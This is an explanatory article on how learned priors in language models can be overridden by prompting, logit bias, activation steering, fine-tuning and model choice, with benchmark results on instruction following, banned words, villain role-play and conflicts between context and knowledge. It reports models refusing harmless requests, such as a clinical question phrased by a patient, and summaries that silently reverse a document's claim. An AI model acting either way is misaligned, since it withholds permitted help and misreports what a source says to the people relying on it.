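# Overriding a language model's learned priors to force outputs it tends to resist

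## What a learned prior is and where it can be overridden

A large language model generates text by repeatedly adding the next word or part of a word to what is already there. Training on vast amounts of writing makes some continuations much more likely than others. A model tends to finish a proverb in the familiar way, use the ordinary value of π and write as a courteous assistant, and these tendencies can persist when a user asks for something different. Each is a learned prior, a tendency left by training to favour some outputs over others before the current request has any effect. Overriding a prior means getting the model to produce an output that the prior disfavours. People often do this for ordinary reasons, such as a teacher wanting plausible wrong answers for a quiz or a programmer needing only data, with no friendly sentence in front of it.

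Methods for overriding a learned prior range from adding a sentence to the prompt to replacing the model. All of them change the probabilities used to choose the next token.

### From text to tokens

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

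The software then picks one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely one. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it still picks "that" about 8% of the time. A setting called temperature divides all the logits before the softmax, and a low temperature widens the gaps between them. The probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1. The chosen token joins the context for the next prediction, so an early choice affects all later predictions.

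### What training does to the probabilities

Developers first pretrain a model, which means training it to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. At each position, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.02 gives a loss of 3.9, and a probability of 0.98 gives a loss of 0.02. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers that make up the model, to reduce the average loss. As a result, the model assigns a probability close to 1 to the continuation of a phrase that recurs thousands of times in the same form.

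Pretraining produces a base model, which can write fluently but has no particular tendency to follow instructions. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introductory guide for researchers, describes base models as treating an instruction as text to complete. Post-training teaches the model to follow instructions. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses to instructions. In reinforcement learning, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones, using either human preferences or, for subjects such as maths and code, answers that a program can check.

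How deeply post-training changes a model remains unsettled, but a shallow change would leave the alternative outputs within reach. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) measured the change by checking where each token in a post-trained model's answer ranked in the base model's list, and treated a token outside the top three as a real shift. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) made a similar comparison for reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The probabilities were almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions in one trained version of a 32-billion-parameter model, and at more than 98% in another. Where they did change, training had mostly moved probability among tokens that were already candidates. Those few positions still mattered a great deal, since putting a small share of the base model's token choices back into the trained model's answers reduced performance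 to the base level. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions. The main tests used competition mathematics, so the percentages may not apply to training in manners or character.

Post-training seems to leave stored facts where pretraining put them. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, swapped internal states between runs on true and false statements and mapped where a swap changed the model's verdict. For Llama-3.1-8B, the maps for the base model and its instruction-following version correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. But the internal direction associated with refusing a request differed between the two.

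All this fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gets its knowledge from pretraining and mainly its format and style from post-training. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) broadly supports the hypothesis but shows that "superficial" can mislead. Laubrock compared models' answers with what simple classifiers could read from their internal states, using six base models and their post-trained versions. On average, post-training made the answers worse at telling human-written from AI-written German texts, although the internal states still separated the two well. It also corrected several base models' wrong answers about whether negated statements were true. In both cases the information was present before and after post-training, but post-training changed how the models used it to answer. In the models where Laubrock traced this change, it began well before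 the final layers.

### Four kinds of prior

Memorised wording is the clearest case of a learned prior. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe a test that asks for a quotation ending in the word "heavy" and supplies the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". A model that has memorised the proverb tends to write "fonder" instead. They attribute such failures to a conflict between the text learned in pretraining and the text in the prompt.

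Remembered facts, or parametric knowledge, produce the same conflict even when no fixed phrase is involved. Another test in that collection redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. The correct answer under the new definition is 4, but the prior favours 3.

The learned priors that most users encounter are conventions of format and style. ChatGPT became notorious for its frequent use of em dashes, and Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen* reports that it kept using them after users told it to stop. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that it would now comply. Priors of this kind are specific to one release of a model, and the next release may not share them.

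The last kind of prior concerns character and values. For example, a novelist asks for a cruel innkeeper and gets one who apologises to his guests by the second page. Refusals belong here too, since a model that declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is also following a tendency from training. Character and refusals come largely from post-training, while wording and facts come largely from pretraining, and format comes from both.

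### Odds, and how small failures add up

Suppose a writer wants a long report without em dashes. At some point in a sentence, the model gives the dash a probability of 0.98 and a comma the remaining 0.02. The odds are 49 to 1 in favour of the dash, so its logit is about 3.9 (the natural logarithm of 49) higher than the comma's.

Now the writer adds an instruction to the prompt that raises the comma's logit by 2. Adding 2 to a logit multiplies the odds by *e*², about 7.4. The odds against the comma fall from 49 to 1 to about 6.6 to 1, so its probability rises from 2% to 1 / (1 + 6.6), or 13%. The writer still sees a dash in almost nine cases out of ten. Under greedy decoding, the writer would see no change, because the dash remains the most likely token until the increase passes 3.9.

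Avoiding dashes entirely is harder in a long text. If the model complies 99% of the time at each of 200 independent places, the chance of a text with no dash is 0.99^200, which is also about 13% (by coincidence). The table extends the same example to larger additions.

| Added to the comma's logit | Chance of a comma at one place | Chance of a comma at all 200 places |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | practically nil |
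| 2 | 13% | practically nil |
| 4 | 53% | practically nil |
| 6 | 89% | practically nil |
| 8 | 98.4% | 4% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 64% |
| 12 | 99.97% | 94% |

At a value between 4 and 6, the writer would probably say that the model was following the instruction, but a document with no dashes needs about twice as much. In real text, the places where a dash could appear are not independent, because each token becomes context for the next and one dash may make another more likely. If dashes cluster this way while their average rate stays the same, more documents will have no dashes, but the rest will have more of them.

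The arithmetic of adding to logits is more than a convenience. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested it on personas to which models give low probability by default. They put growing numbers of in-character answers into the prompt and also pushed on the model's internal activations. A simple sum described the results:

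log-odds of the persona's answer = *b* + *a* · *m* + *γ* · *N*^(1−*α*)

Here *b* is the prior, *m* is the strength of the internal push, and *N* is the number of examples in the prompt. The constants *a*, *γ* and *α* are fitted to the data. The exponent makes each additional example count slightly less than the one before. On held-out settings, the predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Because the sum is in log-odds, the probability follows an S-shaped curve, changing little at first and then sharply over a short range. In the dash example *b* is −3.9, so the probability passes 50% when the other two terms add up to 3.9. The formula fits averages over many prompts better than it fits single prompts, and it fails when the internal push is too strong.

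The effect of an instruction varies a good deal from prompt to prompt. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured the probability of a word in 2,500 one-word-answer questions before and after adding an instruction not to use that word. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, produced the forbidden word in 5% of samples where the prior probability had been below 0.2 and in 44% where it had been 0.8 or more, so the strength of the prior predicts failure. But among the questions with a strong prior, the instruction cut the word's probability by 0.90 on average where it succeeded and by only 0.19 where it failed. Part of that gap follows from the definition of failure, which selects cases where the word stayed likely. Even so, an instruction clearly does not change the logit by the same amount everywhere, so a figure such as "raises the logit by 2" applies only to one prompt at one position.

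### Where each method acts

The writer with the dashes can intervene at five points.

The first is the input. It can include an instruction to use commas, sample paragraphs without dashes, or a source document in the desired style. It can also include a prefill, which is text placed in the model's own turn that the model continues as if it had written it. Jurafsky and Martin note that prompting does not change the weights. It changes only the context and the activations, which are the numbers that pass through the network as it processes a text.

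Activation steering changes a model's activations directly. An engineer runs the model on passages with dashes and passages without, then subtracts the average activations for the first set from those for the second. The engineer adds the resulting direction at a chosen layer while the model writes. If this works, the comma's output logit rises without any instruction in the prompt.

After the network produces its logits, software can alter them before a token is chosen. OpenAI offers a logit bias setting for this on some models. According to *Class CompletionCreateParams.LogitBias*, a page in its programmer documentation, the system adds the bias to the logits before sampling, and a value of −100 should ban a token while 100 should force it. In the example, a bias of −5 on the dash would raise the comma's probability to about 75%, and −100 would leave the dash no realistic chance. However,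 the setting applies to tokens, while the writer's rule is about punctuation. OpenAI warns that a leading space can change how a word splits into tokens, and a dash may likewise have several token forms, each needing its own entry. Constrained decoding goes further and, at each step, bars every token that would break a rule.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The writer, or more likely a company with the same problem, trains the finished model further on a small set of dash-free texts, which gives the comma a higher starting probability in every later conversation. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that fine-tuning is closely related to steering. One layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights **W** and adds a constant **b**. Fine-tuning changes **W** and sometimes **b**, while steering amounts to adding something to **b** alone. The effect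 of fine-tuning can therefore depend on the input, whereas a steering vector adds the same quantity whatever the text.

Finally, the writer can change models. The odds of 49 to 1 are specific to one model, and a base model or another company's assistant may give the comma a probability of 0.4 without special prompting. The writer can also use a handoff, in which a second model continues a text the first one began. However, Breunig (2026) observes in *The Problem is Prompt Debt* that developers repeat an instruction many times when it goes against a model's training, and that prompts tuned this way to one model may fail on its successor.

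The choice of method often depends on what access someone has to the model. Anyone with a chat window can alter the input. Steering requires access to the model's internals, which usually means a model with downloadable weights. Logit bias depends on whether the vendor supports it.

### Inability, resistance and the measures of success

An override can fail because the model lacks the skill or because it resists, meaning that it could produce the output but follows its prior instead. The word "resists" implies no intention. Testing the same skill where no prior works against it can distinguish the two causes. In one test from McKenzie and colleagues, a model must copy a sentence containing the typing error "prios". Small models typically copied it correctly and larger ones more often corrected it to "priors", which rules out a lack of copying skill. Those models date from 2023 or earlier,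 and in some families the largest had already begun to regain accuracy.

Current agents show the same separation on longer tasks. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for models that use software tools, adds instructions to tasks that a reference model could otherwise solve. In 30.6% of failed attempts, the agent passed every check on the task itself but broke an instruction. Laubrock's results complicate this separation, because a model can hold the right information internally but be unable to use it to produce the answer. Repeating the request more firmly may not help in that case, and a wrong answer is weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

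In the simplest sense, an output complies if it meets the request throughout, but compliance can also be partial. In 40% of the failures in Rana's experiment, the instruction lowered the forbidden word's probability by more than 0.1, but not by enough. In 33% it lowered the probability by less than that or left it unchanged, and in 27% it raised it. A count of violations would treat all these failures alike. Free-form writing can mix compliance and violation more subtly. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) sorts responses to an instruction to give purely strategic advice, with no reasoning about values. Some responses comply fully, and others add a short ethical aside. Others would pass a keyword search because they express values in strategic terms, such as by advising that honesty is the best policy strategically.

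Reversion is a return to the default after an override has taken effect. It can happen within one answer, as when suppressed dashes reappear on page three, or after further training. A test that checks only the opening sentence will miss reversion later in the answer.

An override can also succeed but damage the model's output. Xu and colleagues measure these effects separately, defining preference as the balance between the wanted and unwanted versions of an answer, and utility as the probability that the model produces a valid answer of either version. In the writer's sentence, suppose a heavy push leaves the comma at a probability of 0.30 and the dash at 0.01, with the other 0.69 spread over tokens that make no sense there. Preference now favours the comma by 30 to 1, but the sentence is ruined more than two-thirds of the time. In their experiments on two models of 7 and 9 billion parameters,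 stronger interventions raised preference until it levelled off, while utility was highest near zero intervention and then declined. This held for both steering and weight changes.

Utility in this sense detects broken text but not a drop in accuracy when the answer is still fluent. Detecting that requires a separate comparison with the model's unconstrained output. For required formats, the difference is called the format tax, defined as accuracy or quality with free-form output minus the same measure with the format imposed. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly in prose and 74% in a prescribed layout has a format tax of six percentage points. Fine-tuning needs a wider check because the new weights are used for every later request, including those unrelated to dashes.

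## Instructions that contradict training conventions

The simplest way to override a learned prior is to put an instruction in the prompt. In 2022, researchers found tasks on which larger models followed such instructions less often than smaller ones. Later models comply far more often, but the same model may follow one kind of contrary instruction nine times out of ten and another kind hardly ever.

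### Larger models and stronger priors

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest in 2022 to find tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. It drew 99 entries, and 11 won prizes. Three of the winning tasks set an instruction against a strong prior: Resisting Correction (copying the sentence with "prios"), Memo Trap (ending the proverb with "heavy") and Redefine (taking π to be 462). In each task, the model chooses between a continuation that follows the instruction and one that follows the prior, so random guessing would score 50%.

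McKenzie and colleagues found that most model families got steadily worse at Memo Trap as model size increased. GPT-4 scored below chance on it and below every GPT-3 model. On Redefine, the largest model in every family did worse than the smallest. Results on Resisting Correction were more mixed, but DeepMind's Chinchilla was the only family whose largest model beat its smallest. The tasks are easy for people. Human annotators checked a sample of each and agreed with every intended answer.

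Training models to follow instructions did not reliably help. The decline on Resisting Correction was steeper in two model families trained this way. On another task, which asks for an alternating series of As and Bs that ends unexpectedly, almost all the larger models continued the pattern and so scored zero. The exceptions were GPT-4 and versions of GPT-3 with extra training.

Another experiment seems to show the opposite. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 examples of each class, such as positive and negative film reviews, with the labels reversed. They scored the models' answers against the true labels, so a model that fully adopted the reversal would score close to zero. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with ordinary labels to 22.5% with reversed ones. Small models kept giving the ordinary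 labels, and the accuracy of the GPT-3 models fell only to chance.

Here too, post-training strengthened the prior. Google's PaLM, a base model, fell as low as 31%, but its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, never dropped below chance. Flan-PaLM had trouble learning from examples only when they contradicted what the label words normally mean. When the labels were the meaningless words "foo" and "bar", the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM beat the equivalent PaLM by 9.6 percentage points.

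The two sets of results are compatible if larger models have stronger priors but also make better use of evidence in the prompt. Memo Trap and Redefine contradict the prior with a single sentence, while the reversed labels came with 32 contradictory examples. Resisting Correction included examples, but they showed ordinary sentences copied exactly, which fits both a model that copies every sentence and one that copies good sentences and corrects bad ones.

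### Eight conventions reversed

IFEval, a widely used test of instruction following, checks ordinary requests such as a word limit or a required keyword. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) is a counterpart for requests that go against training. Its eight types of instruction reverse the habits of people who write example answers for supervised fine-tuning, who favour correct facts, tidy formatting and well-commented code. Experts wrote the first questions, language models generated more, and human reviewers removed the faulty ones, leaving 1,012 questions in 23 subjects, half in English and half in Chinese.

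| Type | What the model has to do | Questions | Lowest and highest English scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question Correction | Point out that no option in a multiple-choice question is right | 90 | 5.9 – 65.9 |
| Intentional Textual Flaws | Include a set number of errors | 86 | 14.0 – 88.4 |
| Code without Comments | Write working code with no comments | 198 | 61.8 – 86.2 |
| Counter-Conventional Formatting | Give several pieces of advice without lists or paragraph breaks | 82 | 16.0 – 72.7 |
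| Deliberately Incorrect Answers | Get an exact number of easy questions wrong | 186 | 0.0 – 93.9 |
| Instructional Induction | Answer a simple question that resembles a standard puzzle | 154 | 38.1 – 70.6 |
| Mid-turn Instruction Modification | Follow only the last of several changing requests | 108 | 39.5 – 84.6 |
| Counterfactual Answering | Answer from a passage that contains a false fact | 108 | 45.7 – 85.2 |

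Language models graded the answers. To check the graders, the team had human experts score two answers to every question. The first grader was right 88% of the time. The team raised this to 98% by choosing the best grader for each type of instruction, adapting the layout of the grading prompt and adding detailed scoring rules with examples.

Among 22 models, OpenAI's o3-high had the best English score, 75.7, followed by o3-mini with 74.7 and GPT-5-high with 73.7. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct came last with 30.4. Models that reason before answering generally did better than versions that do not. Skill with ordinary instructions was a poor predictor of performance on the reversed ones. For example, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct ranked fifth on IFEval but fifteenth on the reversed version.

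The overall scores hide large differences between types of instruction. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 72.0 on code without comments and 61.7 on answering from a false passage, but zero on deliberately incorrect answers in English. That task requires an exact number of errors, so a model that makes some errors can still score zero. On the Chinese versions it scored 26.2. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest score of any model on flawed multiple-choice questions but only 32.6 on deliberately incorrect answers, while Claude 4 Opus scored 90.3 on deliberately incorrect answers and 29.6 on flawed questions. For a teacher who wants wrong answers for a quiz, the score on that task is more useful than the overall ranking.

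The language of the request can matter as much as its type. When asked for deliberately incorrect answers, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking scored 58.4 in English and 94.6 in Chinese. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because its developers are Chinese, but Kimi-K2 and the DeepSeek-V3 models also come from Chinese companies, and their overall scores in the two languages are within three points of each other.

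Not every type tests whether a model obeys an explicit instruction. In one flawed question, a cup full of water weighs 150 grams, and 100 grams after someone pours out two-thirds of the water. The correct weight for the empty cup is 75 grams, but the options are 25, 35, 45 and 55. Claude 4 Opus worked out the correct weight, noted that it wasn't an option and chose 45 anyway. Nothing in the prompt told it to reject the question, so its choice could also be read as following the usual rules of a multiple-choice test. Other failures depend on how an instruction is interpreted. GPT-OSS-120B had to describe 23 high-protein foods without "bullet point format" and produced a numbered list, which counted as a failure.

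Many of the failures appear to be resistance rather than inability. When the team drew 32 answers to each question and kept the best one, four of the five models tested scored close to 90 or higher. Those scores overstate what a user would get, because the user would need some way to find the compliant answer, and a grader that is wrong 2% of the time has 32 chances to accept a bad one.

Later models have scored slightly higher. ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) lists Gemini 3 Pro at 80.6, ByteDance's Seed1.8 at 80.3, GPT-5 High at 78.9, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 75.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 70.2. Some of the increase probably comes from differences in testing, since GPT-5 averaged 74.9 across the two languages in the original experiment. The gain of about five points from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro is better evidence of progress, because both scores come from the same set of tests.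 All five models predate the current generation.

A particular model may also lack the prior that a question is meant to oppose. *ReFormBench* (2026) therefore collects each model's unconstrained answer first and then chooses format requirements that would change it. It also describes Harness-IF, a 2026 test that observes how coding agents behave without a rule and then measures their compliance with rules that oppose their defaults.

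### Small models and wrong answers

In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) looked more closely at requests for wrong answers. They gave five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 the same questions under an ordinary instruction and a contrary one. The contrary instruction was to choose an incorrect option, report the opposite of a text's sentiment or double the answer to an arithmetic problem. Of the questions a model answered correctly under the ordinary instruction, the failure rate is the percentage for which it gave the correct answer again when told not to. The table shows this rate for four of the nine datasets.

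| Model size (billions of parameters) | Reading comprehension (RACE-Middle) | School science (ARC-Challenge) | Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | Arithmetic (MultiArith) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 95.7% | 79.8% | 93.6% | 60.7% |
| 2 | 98.0% | 92.1% | 84.1% | 21.5% |
| 4 | 80.7% | 36.1% | 36.8% | 19.9% |
| 9 | 25.1% | 20.1% | 49.9% | 5.2% |
| 27 | 4.2% | 0.5% | 8.6% | 17.7% |

The smallest models mostly ignored the instruction, while the largest usually obeyed it. The middle rows are less impressive than they look, because the 9-billion-parameter model did no better than random guessing. It picked the correct answer 25.1% of the time on reading comprehension, which has four options, and 49.9% of the time on film reviews, which have two labels.

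Each figure is an average over three wordings of the instruction. Wording mattered most for medium-sized models. On school science, the standard deviation across wordings was 28 percentage points for the 4-billion-parameter model and less than half a point for the largest model. The S-shaped curve that Bigelow and colleagues found for personas would produce this pattern, because a small change has the most effect near the middle of the curve.

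Larger models generally did better here, unlike in the 2022 contest, but the results are not directly comparable because the tasks were different and all the Qwen3.5 models had received post-training, while most of the earlier models had not. On MultiArith, however, the largest model solved 97% of the problems but failed to double the answer more often than the 9-billion-parameter model did. Farajidizaji and Raina also switched off the models' reasoning mode. For multiple-choice and sentiment questions, they read only the scores for the first token of the answer, so a model had to identify the right answer and avoid it in a single step.

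### Why "do not mention X" can backfire

A ban on a word normally has to include the word. In psychology, ironic rebound is the finding that people who try not to think of a white bear may think of it more. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, looked for a similar effect in nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B. Each of their 5,000 prompts introduces a topic, such as farm animals, and forbids a word, such as "sheep". Up to 1,024 tokens of other text follow. This text is either related to the topic, grammatical but nearly empty of content, or a repetition of what surrounds it. The researchers then measured the probability that the forbidden word would come next:

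rebound in bits = log₂ *p*(word after this much text) − average log₂ *p*(word after the longest texts)

A rebound of one bit means the word is twice as likely as after the longest texts. Most models showed a rebound straight after the ban. It was strongest with text related to the topic and weakest with repetition. GPT-OSS-20B was the exception, with little or negative rebound.

The baseline limits what can be concluded from these figures. Models are often more likely to use a word that has just appeared, whether or not the prompt forbids it. A word could therefore be more likely soon after the ban than a thousand tokens later, even if the ban had reduced its probability throughout. The prompts are also artificial, and the team measured probabilities without generating full answers.

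Rana more directly compared the probability of the same word with and without the ban. The ban raised it in about one in six of the 2,500 questions. Among failures, this happened mostly where the model was unlikely to use the word without the ban. In the 62 failures where the prior probability was below 0.2, the ban raised it by an average of 0.41. So a writer who adds a long list of forbidden words as a precaution may cause some to appear that otherwise wouldn't have.

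Mann and colleagues also looked for the cause inside Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They disabled its attention heads one at a time and measured the change in the forbidden word's probability. An attention head brings information from earlier tokens to the current position, and this model has more than a thousand. About 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. Heads in the first eight layers tended to suppress the word, but the strongest suppressors were in layers 8 to 13 and the strongest amplifiers were in layers 12 to 17.

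Rana's analysis of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct points to a later stage, with successful and failed bans diverging in the last six of 28 layers. Most of the push towards the forbidden word came from the feed-forward networks, the parts of each layer that process one position at a time. For words with a high prior probability, the final layer's feed-forward network added 12.4 to the word's logit when the ban failed and 9.7 when it succeeded. Attention lowered the logit, but only by about one.

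Rana also tested the intuitive explanation that the model attends to the forbidden word and overlooks "do not". The word received more attention than the negation in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so this pattern cannot explain why some attempts failed. The two analyses used different models and methods, and it is unclear whether their results conflict or reflect different mechanisms.

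### Villains without cunning

Instructions can also conflict with the character that post-training gives a model. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested this with 800 characters from existing fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels: moral paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. The prompt told the model that it was an expert actor and supplied a profile of the character and a scene. Other language models then looked for lapses in the portrayal and gave each a severity from 1 to 5. The score for a character was:

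*S* = 5 − 0.5*D* − 0.1*D*ₘ + 0.15*T*

*D* is the sum of the severities, *D*ₘ is the largest of them, and *T* is the number of turns the character speaks, which adjusts for the greater room for error in longer dialogues.

The average score was 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The score fell most between the second and third levels, so the difficulty seems to begin with selfishness rather than cruelty. The fall is consistent but not enormous: for dialogues of equal length, the difference between paragons and villains is about what a character would lose if its worst lapse were one point more severe.

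Models often replaced scheming with open aggression. In one scene from a fantasy novel, a manipulative queen tries to talk her way into the tower of a suspicious king. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match in which she insulted him, gave away valuable information for nothing and provoked him into physical threats. GLM-4.6, the best of the 18 models at playing villains, kept the scene as a battle of wits. A novelist who asks for a scheming character may therefore get an openly aggressive one, and a quick check for hostile dialogue would not catch the mistake.

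Yi and colleagues attribute the problem to safety training, which discourages deceit and manipulation. Their evidence is that hypocritical, deceitful and selfish villains lost the most points, and that Claude models did much worse at playing villains than on a general leaderboard of users' preferences. This is plausible, but they did not compare the same models before and after safety training. Some of their figures fit the explanation badly. Villains described as loyal lost more points on average than those described as cruel, which suggests that characters with mixed traits are hard for other reasons. Changing the prompt between "you are" and "you are playing" or letting the model reason first made almost no difference.

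### Repetition, examples and positive wording

When a model doesn't follow an instruction, developers usually repeat it more forcefully. Breunig found that the leaked system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Fable states one copyright rule six times. Claude Code's prompt tells the model seven times to send several tool requests in one response. According to O'Reilly, Breunig and Srihari Sriraman saw the same habit in the prompts of six major coding agents, with labels that escalate from "IMPORTANT" to "CRITICAL". These prompts are good evidence that professional developers find a single statement insufficient, but weaker evidence that repetition works, because nobody outside the companies knows how often the models broke the rule when it was stated once and how often when it was stated six times.

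Examples have better experimental support. The reversed-label results show that a few dozen can change how a large model interprets a familiar word, if instruction tuning has not made its prior too strong. The examples probably need to show the conflict itself. If a model keeps correcting errors in quotations, the examples would be sentences copied with their errors intact, since the error-free examples in Resisting Correction did not solve the problem. Long examples take up space in the prompt, and Wei and colleagues tested classification rather than long pieces of writing.

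Positive wording tells the model what to do instead of what to avoid, for example "write in continuous paragraphs" instead of "do not use bullet points". Rana recommends it for banned words, as do Mann and colleagues, but neither tested it. Rana expects it to help when naming a word makes the model more likely to use it, but not when the ban is simply too weak. A positive instruction might also help by making a particular alternative more likely, though this too is untested. For bans with no natural positive form, Rana suggests naming a category instead of the word, such as "cities" instead of "Paris", or checking the finished text with a program. Software can also block the word during generation.

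Repetition creates what Breunig calls prompt debt. Each time users report an error, developers add or strengthen a rule, and a new rule can change how the model responds to an old one. A prompt with dozens of these rules becomes hard for colleagues to understand and risky to edit. Even wording that seems irrelevant can change the response. In one study that Breunig cites, Anthropic's Opus declined a clinical question all ten times when it was phrased as a patient would ask it, but answered all ten times when it was phrased as a physician would, although the facts were identical.

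The rules also fit the habits of one model, and Anthropic warns in its guidance for Fable that instructions written for earlier models can make its output worse. Breunig sees the consequence in a 2026 report by Datadog, a software monitoring company, which found that the ageing GPT-4o was still the most-used model in March. Cost and inertia could also explain GPT-4o's continued use. He cites more direct evidence from a Berkeley-led study, which found that companies stay with older models because newer ones break their existing agents.

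Breunig proposes defining the desired behaviour with tests instead of prose and letting software search for a prompt that passes them. When a new model arrives, developers can rerun the search instead of rewriting dozens of rules by hand. The method depends on having a test for the behaviour. A test for em dashes takes one line of code, but judging whether a villain is cunning enough needs a human reader or another language model.

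## Context that contradicts what the model knows

A prompt can override a fact the model learned in training by stating a different one. For example, a user might paste in a travel article that places the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, although the model's training data placed it in Paris many thousands of times. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. It differs from a request for a deliberately wrong answer because the article does not tell the model how to handle the discrepancy, and from further training on a false fact because the model's weights do not change.

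A model can handle one request about the article and fail at another. "Summarise this article" only requires it to repeat the claim. "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" tests whether it follows the article or its parametric knowledge. "Which river runs through the city where the Eiffel Tower stands?" requires it to take Berlin from the article and then the Spree from its parametric knowledge.

### Repeating the claim

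Contradicting a model's learned priors barely affects its ability to copy text from a passage. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tested six models on extracting the sentence that answered a question. The models' performance changed little when the passage contradicted their priors, and some did slightly better when the passage was absurd.

A summary gives the prior more room, because the model chooses the words. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of documents, each presented as the conclusion of a large study. The two documents in a pair were the same except that the central claim either agreed with what models believe or opposed it. The team then compared how often models summarised the two versions faithfully, counting a faithful summary with a separate disclaimer as a success:

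faithfulness gap = % faithful when the claim agrees − % faithful when it opposes

All 22 model versions had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The gap was 7.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 and 26.1 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap and summarised only 66.7% of the opposing documents faithfully. Asking for reasoning before the summary made some models worse and widened the gap for the larger Llama to 40.7 points.

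Most of the increase came from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. During this stage, the gap for the 70-billion-parameter Tulu-3 rose from 4.2 to 31.2 points. On safety-sensitive documents, the share of its summaries that reversed the claim without saying so rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. These reversals were concentrated in subjects such as health misinformation and social bias, so a model would probably reverse the claim in an article about a misplaced landmark less often than the overall figures suggest.

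A language model graded these summaries, and its own priors can affect its grades. Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o's grading with a person's on 50 answers and found an agreement of 0.79, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 between two people. In one case, GPT-4o rejected an answer that matched the passage because the passage was factually wrong. This is a smaller worry for Zahraei and colleagues' results, because they report an agreement of 0.95 for their own grader.

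### Choosing between the passage and memory

Older experiments on this choice seem to contradict each other. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues (2024) found that models adopted the passage's answer about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the difference to the passages. Longpre's team replaced only a name, so a passage could put the Eiffel Tower in Berlin but still beside the Seine. Xie's team used fluent passages that supported the false answer throughout.

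Jeripity Venkata divides such experiments into three regimes. If the passage stands alone, its quality matters most. If the model's own answer is also in the conversation, how well the model has learned the fact matters most. If the prompt specifies which source to use, that instruction outweighs everything else.

The tests used 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film. Each question came with one sentence stating a false answer. In the second regime, the model's original answer appeared in its earlier turn, and the user then said a new source disagreed. In the third, Jeripity Venkata took 100 questions and told the models either to use only the document or to use only their own knowledge. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

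| Model | False sentence alone | After the model had answered | After it had answered, best-known third of facts | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

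Four of the five models followed a single false sentence more than 90% of the time, while Llama did so 72.0% of the time for the best-known facts. Some of Llama's resistance was reasonable, since one sentence named an Assyrian king as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. When told to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer almost every time.

Once the model had answered, it was less likely to follow a false sentence about a more popular subject. Each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of a subject's Wikipedia page views, a factor of about 2.7, lowered the odds of following the false sentence by 31% to 40%. A landmark with ten times the page views of another would therefore have odds about 58% to 69% lower. This fits the arithmetic of logits, in which overriding a stronger prior requires a larger change in the logits.

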